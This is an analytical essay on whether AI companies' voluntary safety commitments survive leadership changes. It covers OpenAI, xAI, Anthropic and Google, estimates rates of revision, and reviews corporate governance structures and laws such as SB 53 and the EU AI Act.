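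OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources listed three possible readings: 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth. A share of 1–2% falls far short under the first two readings but was on schedule under the third, because the team closed only ten months after the pledge. The 20% was also a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of its later total. If that total doubled every year, 5% of the 2023 amount would have been only 1.25% of the total two years later.

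Five of the sources said the team's shortage of chips got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal. Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, never came back to work after the crisis, so the team lost the only person with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the shortage had been there from the start. Both accounts can be true, since the team had existed for only four months before the crisis. OpenAI was probably already giving the team too few chips in the autumn of 2023, and losing Sutskever made it harder to get more.

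Altman was chief executive both when OpenAI made the pledge and when it closed the team, so anyone checking only for a new chief executive would classify the company's leadership as stable. But the crisis changed who had influence below him.

Sutskever formally resigned in May 2024 and Leike followed within days. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for compute. His public account is valuable support for Kahn's reporting, because Kahn's sources were anonymous and several feared losing their jobs or shares. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike publicly and put more weight on testing the models then in development than on theories about controlling future ones. That emphasis is a reason for changing the plan, but they didn't say what had happened to the 20%.

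OpenAI moved the team's remaining members, about 25 people, to other research groups. Holmes argued in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that safety researchers might achieve more there than in an isolated team, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt it. Many of the people the change depended on soon left. Fortune (2024) named eight more safety researchers who had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman.

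### OpenAI's safety leaders who left in 2026

Two more senior safety staff left OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Both exits became public in July, though Axios grouped them with the wave of departures in August.

Johannes Heidecke had run safety systems at OpenAI since 2024. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that his work covered the tests for dangerous abilities that OpenAI runs before releasing a model. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in a new post covering both research and safety. Saachi Jain temporarily took over Heidecke's job. By Stan's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. The end of Superalignment falls just outside that period.

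OpenAI gave much the same reason as in 2024. According to 金融界's *OpenAI安全系统负责人海德克即将离职* (2026), a Chinese report based on *Business Insider*, a spokesperson said that good safety decisions require understanding what a model can do, and good research decisions require understanding how it might affect safety. The argument has some force, because a separate safety team can learn about a dangerous ability too late to influence the design. But when a test could delay a model, a manager responsible for both research and safety has to choose between them, and nobody outside research is in a position to object.

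Joshua Achiam's case shows that a safety leader can lose authority well before leaving. *OpenAI再失一名元老！敢跟马斯克拍桌子，Anthropic创始人给他送奖杯* (智东西, 2026) reports that he became head of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and chief futurist on 11 February 2026, a post he held for less than six months. OpenAI disbanded the team when he changed jobs, though it said the members were still doing similar work. *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧* (吕, 2026) reports that the move also took away his power to review new products before launch. If so, the change that mattered for safety came five months before he left. Achiam said he had no specific reason for leaving.

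OpenAI did not withdraw a published commitment after either departure. But a company can keep promising to test every model while a new team runs the tests less thoroughly.

### xAI's missed deadline

xAI began missing its safety commitments before most of its founders left. It was one of 16 companies that promised, around the time of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit in February 2025. By then it had published only a draft, and it said a revised version would follow within three months. It missed that May deadline and published the framework in August. It also released its Grok 4 model in July without a safety report, which it published in August.

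No more than three of Musk's eleven co-founders had left by that point. Most of the co-founders were still at the company in January 2026, when regulators in several countries began investigating Grok for producing sexualised images of real people, including children. xAI's safety record was so poor before most of the co-founders left that a further decline afterwards would be hard to detect, and Musk was in control throughout. Upheaval below him is therefore a weak explanation for the missed deadline.

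### Anthropic's eight revisions under the same leaders

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what safeguards each one requires. Anthropic has revised it eight times since. Dario Amodei was chief executive and all seven co-founders were still at the company throughout, so leadership changes can't explain any of the revisions. The table is based on the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

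| Version | Date | Main changes | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; an overall argument for safety instead of fixed tests; new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mixed |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Mixed |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
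| 3.0 | February 2026 | No more promise to hold models back whatever rivals do; new risk reports, public goals and outside reviews | Looser on pausing, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research; Anthropic notes that it may pause even when not obliged to | Clarification |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Anthropic's trust can ask for outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tighter |
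| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Fewer staff see complete risk reports; Anthropic must disclose when it cuts material from the public version | Mixed |

Some of the early changes relaxed rules that Anthropic had just failed to meet. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted a few lapses under the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left basic methods for drawing out a model's full abilities out of some tests, and not designed one set to establish the safety margin the policy called for. The new version doubled the interval between full tests and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said that the lapses posed minimal risk, that rushing tests made them worse, and that the science couldn't yet support a precise margin. Each reason is plausible, but Anthropic judged its own compliance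 and then rewrote the rules.

The timing of Version 2.2 raises a similar question, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard only eight days before first applying it to a model. Anthropic explained that the main danger was large numbers of people misusing an unguarded model, and that a trick that defeats the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft by an employee.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, called version 3.0 the most significant update yet to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, with version 3.0, it split the policy into plans it expected to carry out whatever other companies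 did and recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The argument is coherent, but every developer in a close race can make it, and a close race is when a promise to pause would be most useful.

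Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving what it calls highly capable models, roughly those that could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither promise applies when the race is close and even one competitor with such a model lacks good safeguards.

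People disagree over whether Anthropic broke its word. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow the subject closely thought it had, and that some now considered such commitments worthless. Anthropic replied in effect that it had always called the policy a living document, and earlier versions did leave room to reconsider if rivals went ahead without similar safeguards. On that reading, the company changed its promise in a way the policy allowed. The disagreement matters for judging Anthropic's honesty but not for estimating how long promises last, because anyone who had relied on the old commitment lost it either way.

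### A delay that no rule required

Nine months later, on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks. He could extend the delay in January if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety and security. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had pushed back the model's training. But Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, described a delay to releases. This difference matters because a company can still use a model it has trained but not released, for example to help build the next one.

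Amodei presented the delay as a choice rather than a response to an incident. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It also started a trial of waiting 14 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require perhaps 60 to 90 days.

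*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, also lists a more recent promise that the company had begun to keep. Earlier that autumn, Anthropic had committed to giving outside evaluators access much like an employee's, and by November some were at work. Anthropic has also met some of its public safety goals early. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. However, Anthropic chose these goals itself and describes them as less than hard commitments.

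So a leader who drops a promise may still do some of what it required. The delay shows that Amodei was willing to slow down in November 2026, when investors didn't seem to mind (the shares rose about 7% when the market opened). It doesn't show what he would do if a delay meant losing Anthropic's place among the leading developers. Public pressure may also have contributed to the decision, regardless of what the policy required. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the months before the delay, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

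### Google and OpenAI also pointed to rivals

In 2018, after staff protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, said that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. Google still promised to follow widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but that commitment is much vaguer than the list it removed.

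Sundar Pichai had announced the original principles and was still Google's chief executive when the company dropped the list. In December 2019 he also became chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent company, when Larry Page stepped down. The pledge lasted more than five years after that change, which is unsurprising because Pichai had made it himself.

OpenAI loosened its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, 16 months after publishing it. The first version came out in December 2023, less than a month after Altman's return. In April 2025, OpenAI added that it might lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment and still keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. It is debatable whether this weakens the commitment, since nothing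 changes in practice until OpenAI uses the clause, but having the option makes the commitment less dependable.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all gave competition as a reason for changing their safety commitments, and the people who had made those commitments were still in charge. If competition was the real reason, a new chief executive at any of the three would have faced the same pressure, much as Williamson argued about takeovers. Commitments could also fail in clusters, as leaders can, because once one developer lowers its safeguards, OpenAI's clause allows OpenAI to lower its own, and Anthropic has less reason to delay.

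The companies may have cited competition because it sounds more respectable than wanting to sell more. Google's new principles, for example, made it easier for the company to bid for military contracts. Nobody outside the companies can be confident how much each motive mattered.

### Do compliance scores follow leadership?

Researchers led by Jennifer Wang scored 16 companies in 2025 on the voluntary commitments that the White House had collected from 2023 onwards. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed checklist and gave credit only for what a company had made public. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, despite having had more fights over control than any other company on the narrow list. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17% on this, and eleven scored zero.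 A zero can mean that a company did nothing or that it kept its security measures secret, which is sometimes sensible.

Researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the frameworks that twelve companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria, taken mainly from risk management in older dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measure the quality of the written frameworks, not whether the companies follow them.

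The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, publishes a broader assessment called the AI Safety Index. Independent experts grade each company in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, with a C worth 2 points and a B worth 3. The next table compares the December 2025 grades with the record of leadership shocks up to that time. It leaves out Alibaba, which is on neither list of companies in that record.

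| Company | Grade | Points | Leadership shock since 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.67 | No |
| OpenAI | C+ | 2.31 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.08 | No |
| xAI | D | 1.17 | No |
| Zhipu | D | 1.12 | No |
| Meta | D | 1.10 | Yes, in its AI unit |
| DeepSeek | D | 1.02 | No |

Whether stable companies score higher depends on which companies are counted. Among the five companies on the narrow list, the three without a shock averaged 1.97 points, and OpenAI and Meta averaged 1.71. Adding Zhipu and DeepSeek, whose founders had stayed in charge, lowers the average for stable companies to 1.61, below that of OpenAI and Meta.

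Five companies are too few to give a clear answer. Even if OpenAI and Meta had scored lowest, there would have been a one-in-ten chance of that happening by luck, because there are ten ways to pick two companies out of five. The companies also differ in size, country, business model and willingness to publish, and any of these could affect a score more than a change of leader does. The scores may rule out the idea that a leadership shock always ruins a company's safety record, but they rule out little else.

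### Rough values for d and q

The cases can still give a rough idea of two quantities in the model of how long a promise lasts: the yearly rate of revision under the same leader (d) and the chance that a shock ends a commitment (q).

| Commitment | Made | What happened | Leader | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google: no weapons or harmful surveillance | June 2018 | Survived Page's exit in 2019; dropped February 2025 | Pichai at Google; Page, then Pichai at Alphabet | d and q |
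| OpenAI: 20% of compute | July 2023 | Team closed May 2024 | Altman, apart from five days | q (disputed) |
| OpenAI: White House commitments | July 2023 | Survived the 2023 crisis; 83% score in 2025 | Altman, apart from five days | q |
| Anthropic: no dangerous models without safeguards | September 2023 | Made conditional February 2026 | Amodei | d |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Exit clause added April 2025 | Altman | d (disputed) |
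| xAI: final risk framework within three months | February 2025 | Published about three months late | Musk | Neither |

The three commitments used to estimate d lasted 6.7, 2.4 and 1.3 years, or 10.4 years in total. Company leaders definitely weakened two of them and arguably the third, which gives a rate of 0.19 to 0.29 a year. This is too high for a typical commitment, because these three are well known partly for having been weakened. If, for each of them, three similar commitments had survived unnoticed for the same length of time, the lower figure would fall to about 0.05. A reasonable range for d is therefore 0.05 to 0.3, so without any shocks, between 22% and 78% of commitments would last five years.

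These figures treat each commitment as a single promise. Someone who relied on one clause of Anthropic's policy, such as the three-month interval between tests, would have seen changes much more often. Anthropic loosened something in at least five of its eight revisions in less than three years.

Three commitments went through a leadership shock, and either none or one of them ended as a result. To avoid an estimate of zero from so few cases, we can start by treating every value of q, the chance that a shock ends a commitment, as equally likely. The estimate after k losses in n shocks is then (k + 1) / (n + 2), which gives 20% for no losses and 40% for one. Two of the three cases come from the same week at OpenAI, and the third was a friendly handover to the person who had made the promise. None was a lasting dismissal, for which q is probably higher. A range of 10% to 50% is about as narrow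 as this evidence allows.

If OpenAI gave the team far too few chips from the start, its computing pledge was already failing under Altman before the board acted, and the case belongs with the revisions. Counting it there would raise the rate calculated for d from 0.19–0.29 to 0.27–0.35 and leave no case in which a shock ended a commitment.

With 0.08 shocks a year, as in the main example, shocks cause between 3% (d = 0.3, q = 0.1) and 44% (d = 0.05, q = 0.5) of losses across these ranges. Even at the upper end, the leaders who made a promise are more likely to weaken it than a shock is to end it.

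## Rules and ownership structures meant to outlast the leaders

Leaders weaken their own safety commitments more often than upheaval ends them, so a rule meant to protect a commitment has to bind the current chief executive as well as the next one. Some AI companies have written a public purpose into their charters or let a charity or trust choose their directors. Governments have also imposed conditions and passed laws. All of these can formally survive a change of leader, but they only work if somebody is able and willing to enforce them.

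### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and to consider the people whom the company's conduct materially affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Public benefit corporation status gives directors more freedom to turn down money. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis says that Twitter's directors would have had to sell to Elon Musk even if they had thought he was the wrong owner. Musk offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth that their duty to shareholders would have obliged them to accept. Under public benefit corporation status, they could have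 weighed the harm to the public against the price.

The law does much less to restrain directors who want to abandon the public purpose. It doesn't say how much weight the purpose should get, and courts will generally accept any informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. People harmed by a model can't sue the directors for getting the balance wrong. Only shareholders can, and they need to own at least 2% of the company between them or, if it is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives Anthropic's closing share price on 20 November as $88.91, so about 22,500 shares would be enough. A rich campaigner could buy that many, but would still have to win the case.

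A company can also give up the status. Since 2020, Delaware has let a public benefit corporation become an ordinary company if the board and a simple majority of the votes agree, unless the charter requires more. Musk's xAI started in 2023 as a benefit corporation under a similar law in Nevada and had dropped the status by May 2024, with Musk still in charge. There is little experience of how the rules would work at a company as large as OpenAI or Anthropic. The publicly traded examples that ABC News names, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller.

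### OpenAI's foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a charity, so it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, to let its 2025 restructuring go ahead. Under the conditions they set, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. This is stricter than the ordinary rule for public benefit corporations, which lets directors balance the two.

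The OpenAI Foundation appoints all the company's directors, and its safety and security committee can order extra precautions or stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair can attend the company's board meetings but can't be one of its directors. OpenAI also agreed that, within a year, at least one other foundation director would not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

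These conditions don't depend on Sam Altman or any other founder, so they would still apply under a new chief executive. But only the attorneys general can enforce the agreements, and they can also agree to change them. Both are elected, so the conditions could lose force after an election in either state as well as after a change at OpenAI.

The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried doubts that the new structure restrains OpenAI much, and told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that the directors are hardly more constrained than they were in 2023. The article overstates Altman's role in saying that he selected the current board, since Adam D'Angelo voted to dismiss him and kept his seat when Altman returned. Fried's main concern is that later directors may be less cooperative than the present ones. He also expects OpenAI to ask the attorneys general for looser terms if the structure hinders a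 stock-market listing.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

At Anthropic, the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust share the power to choose directors. The Trust's trustees have no financial stake in the company.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
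| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can choose all three without support from the public. Dario Amodei owns only about 2% of Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* (2026), and the founders' control depends on the Class F share. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, but their Class N shares give them no say in the general vote. Both still have influence because they supply Anthropic with computing power, and Google has agreed to provide more financing on certain conditions.

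The four current trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. The fifth seat is vacant. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote, and investors cannot vote a trustee out.

Trustees must notify the board's nominating committee before they appoint anyone. Nasdaq normally expects only independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts companies that one holder controls. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and co-founder, on the committee. The committee can't veto appointments, but a founder will hear about new trustees before they take office.

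According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management. If Dario Amodei wanted to drop a safety commitment, the trustees' main option would be to choose directors who would overrule or dismiss him. If the three directors elected by the founders supported him, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against him. OpenAI's board also dismissed Altman with four votes in 2023. Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval. Whoever gives that approval has considerable power, because the trust's other three seats are not a majority of the board.

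Until recently the trust's majority on Anthropic's board was mostly theoretical. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, says the trust's directors became a majority on 14 April 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. By then Anthropic had dropped its promise to hold back dangerous models whatever its rivals did. The majority lasted less than seven weeks, because Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, and loops reported that his seat was still empty on 7 October. While it was empty, Amodei could use his tie-breaking vote on policy but not to save his own job, because the tie-break doesn't apply when he has a conflict of interest.

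### Who can overrule Anthropic's trust

Gioino reported that, before the listing, a large enough majority of Anthropic's investors could abolish the trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Fried thought this "kill switch" made the arrangement workable, because trustees who feared losing their position wouldn't push investors too far. But loops found no such power in the company's charter, which let Anthropic convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only if the trust agreed. The power was presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might have limited whom the trust could appoint.

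On 22 October, four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, had asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and announce any changes to it. The critique accepted that other groups might need some power over the trust, if only to reassure investors, and objected mainly to the secrecy. The objection is reasonable, because outsiders can't judge how long a safeguard will last unless they know who can abolish it.

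The listing seems to have moved much of this power from investors to insiders. The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. This fits a September report in Business Standard, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), that employees would get tie-breaking votes on some issues. So if Amodei abandoned a safety commitment with the support of the other founders and most of the staff, the trust might not be able to stop him. Those founders and employees would also have the most to lose if the trust tried to dismiss him.

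### What happens when Anthropic's founders leave

According to Lichtenberg, the Class F share disappears after 90 days in which fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it, so at least five would have to leave. If leaving Anthropic also meant leaving that company, and each founder left independently at Carta's rate of 0.07 a year, the chance of losing at least five would be about 3% within five years, 23% within ten and 76% within twenty. These founders may well leave in groups, so the share could disappear sooner or last much longer than these estimates imply.

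Founder control would become more concentrated before it ended. The founders decide by majority how to cast the Class F votes, so if only three remained, two people could control 50.1% of the general vote. If the founders can't agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes. Public investors would then decide the outcome, perhaps just when the company most needed protection from them.

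Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. If the three seats that shareholders elect are spread evenly across the groups, shareholders can fill only one a year. This would slow down a hostile buyer, but also shareholders who wanted to remove directors for ignoring safety.

The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would keep electing most of the board. Mowshowitz expects it to run the company at that point, though he sees it as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support that view, since they may be good at spotting a dishonest chief executive but less able to judge whether a test for dangerous abilities is adequate.

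Anthropic has also planned for someone outside the trust acquiring the Class T share. KSL reports that the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. But the new holder would choose most of the directors, and the law gives directors broad discretion in interpreting those provisions.

### Laws that apply to every leader

A company's new leader can't cancel a law by changing a policy or replacing the board. Three laws cover much of what AI companies had promised voluntarily.

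| Law | Position in December 2026 | Main duties | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
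| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53's main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The state's attorney general can seek a fine if such a company breaks its own published framework. But the company writes the framework and can weaken it later if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic added conditions to its promise to pause and published its reasons, so this rule would not have prevented the change.

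SB 53 therefore gives more protection against leaders who quietly ignore a promise than against leaders who openly revise it. This is useful after a change of leader, when a successor might leave the old policy on the website but stop paying for the tests. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, and safety staff are most likely to notice such neglect. But many promises are outside its scope. For example, OpenAI pledged computing power to its Superalignment team, and SB 53 doesn't require a company to include research budgets in its framework.

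The fines are small for companies of this size. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the company took in $1 million every eight minutes. If revenue stayed at that level for a year, a 3% fine under the EU rules would be about $2 billion. A company might fear the publicity of a court case more than the fine.

The EU rules go further because a developer has to deal with serious risks whether or not it ever promised to. The European Commission can fine a company and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code that sets out one way to comply. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A new leader could withdraw from the code, but the company would still have to obey the law. In practice, the law's strictness depends on how much the Commission demands, and the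 Commission has been able to fine these companies for only a few months.

Legislators can undo all three laws. Congress could override the two state laws, and in December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A company may find it easier to lobby for a weaker law than to explain why it broke its own promise. But a law takes longer to change than a company policy, and the debate is public.

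### Should AI leaders be hard to remove?

The case for founder control is strong when the founders mean what they promise. Keeping a promise to delay a model costs money when shareholders most want to earn it. Leaders who could lose their jobs over a bad quarter have a reason to give way, while founders with a majority of the votes can accept the loss. Anthropic makes this case in its prospectus, where it calls its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The co-founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens their financial reason to break a promise, though not their desire to beat competitors.

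Investors have often done well under founder control. According to Lichtenberg, the finance professor Jay Ritter found that technology companies with unequal share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be only because founders of the best companies can demand better terms. The comparison also doesn't measure whether founders kept promises that cost shareholders money.

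Critics of founder control can point out that Amodei, Altman and Sundar Pichai all kept their jobs after their companies loosened safety commitments. If a founder who can't be removed stops believing in a promise, outsiders can do little except wait or turn to the law. SpaceX is the extreme case. Its charter makes Musk almost impossible to dismiss, and his AI company missed its own safety deadline while he was in full control.

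The earlier model of how long promises last can show when making leaders easier to remove would help. If a stronger board causes an extra 0.03 forced exits a year, each with a 70% chance of ending the commitment, it adds 0.03 × 0.7 = 0.021 to the yearly rate of loss. But fear of dismissal also stops leaders from making some of the revisions they would otherwise have made.

| Revisions a year without the board | Share the board must prevent to break even | Survives five years without the board | With a board that prevents 30% |
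|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 14% | 47% | 53% |
| 0.03 | 70% | 86% | 81% |

These figures leave out every other kind of leadership shock. Making leaders easy to remove helps if they would otherwise revise their promises often, but does harm if they would rarely do so. The record of AI companies suggests a yearly revision rate of 0.05 to 0.3, so a board would have to prevent between 7% and 42% of revisions for easy removal to be worth the extra upheaval. Whether a board could do that depends mostly on who elects it. Directors who answer to investors might prevent no revisions, or might dismiss a leader for refusing to make one.

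### When guardians are hard to remove

People with no financial stake can also misuse the power to dismiss, even though giving it to them seems to solve this problem. In a paper that Gioino describes, Fried and Idan Reiter call this danger the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it agreed that independent directors, who would choose their own successors, could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that they would not renew the licence of the company that sold the ice cream in Israel.

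Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven American states sold pension fund holdings worth almost $1 billion. Unilever's market value fell by $20–26 billion over the next few months, though other things probably contributed to the fall. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

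Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman kept his job and the directors who distrusted him lost their seats. He thinks guardians need to know that investors can remove them, so that they push the company only as far as investors will accept. This would avoid some disastrous fights, but the guardians would back down when keeping a promise would cost investors a great deal, which is when the promise matters most. Fried's evidence is also thin, since by his count only three companies have ever had guardians who could overrule investors.

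### Is an occasional dismissal a good sign?

Boards exist partly to replace leaders who fail or mislead them, so an occasional dismissal may show that oversight works. A company whose board never dismisses anyone could have excellent leaders, or a board that is too weak or too friendly to act. The leadership forecast counts both justified dismissals and destructive power struggles as shocks, but someone relying on a safety commitment should welcome a justified dismissal.

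A long period without a dismissal is only weak evidence that a board isn't independent. Suppose an observer thinks a board is equally likely to be independent or captive. An independent board dismisses a leader at the forecast's rate of 0.06 a year, and a captive one never does. An independent board has an e^(−0.6) = 55% chance of going ten years without a dismissal, so after ten such years the observer should lower the probability of independence from 50% to 0.55 / (0.55 + 1), or about 35%. Anthropic has never dismissed a chief executive, but this gives outsiders very little evidence about its trust.

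A dismissal is stronger evidence, but only of what the board cared about. A board that removes a leader over weak sales shows that it watches sales. It also matters whether the decision lasts. OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman in 2023 but could not keep him out. Leaders who watched that reversal have less to fear from their own boards than before.

OpenAI's safety committee can also exercise oversight without dismissing the chief executive, by stopping a release. That threatens employees' jobs and shares much less than removing a popular leader does. Investors took Anthropic's six-week delay calmly in November 2026, but Amodei chose that delay himself, whereas a committee would be imposing one on a leader who objected. If an imposed delay lasted long enough for a rival to take the lead, the chief executive could threaten to leave and take the researchers along, and the committee would face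 much the same choice as OpenAI's board did in 2023.
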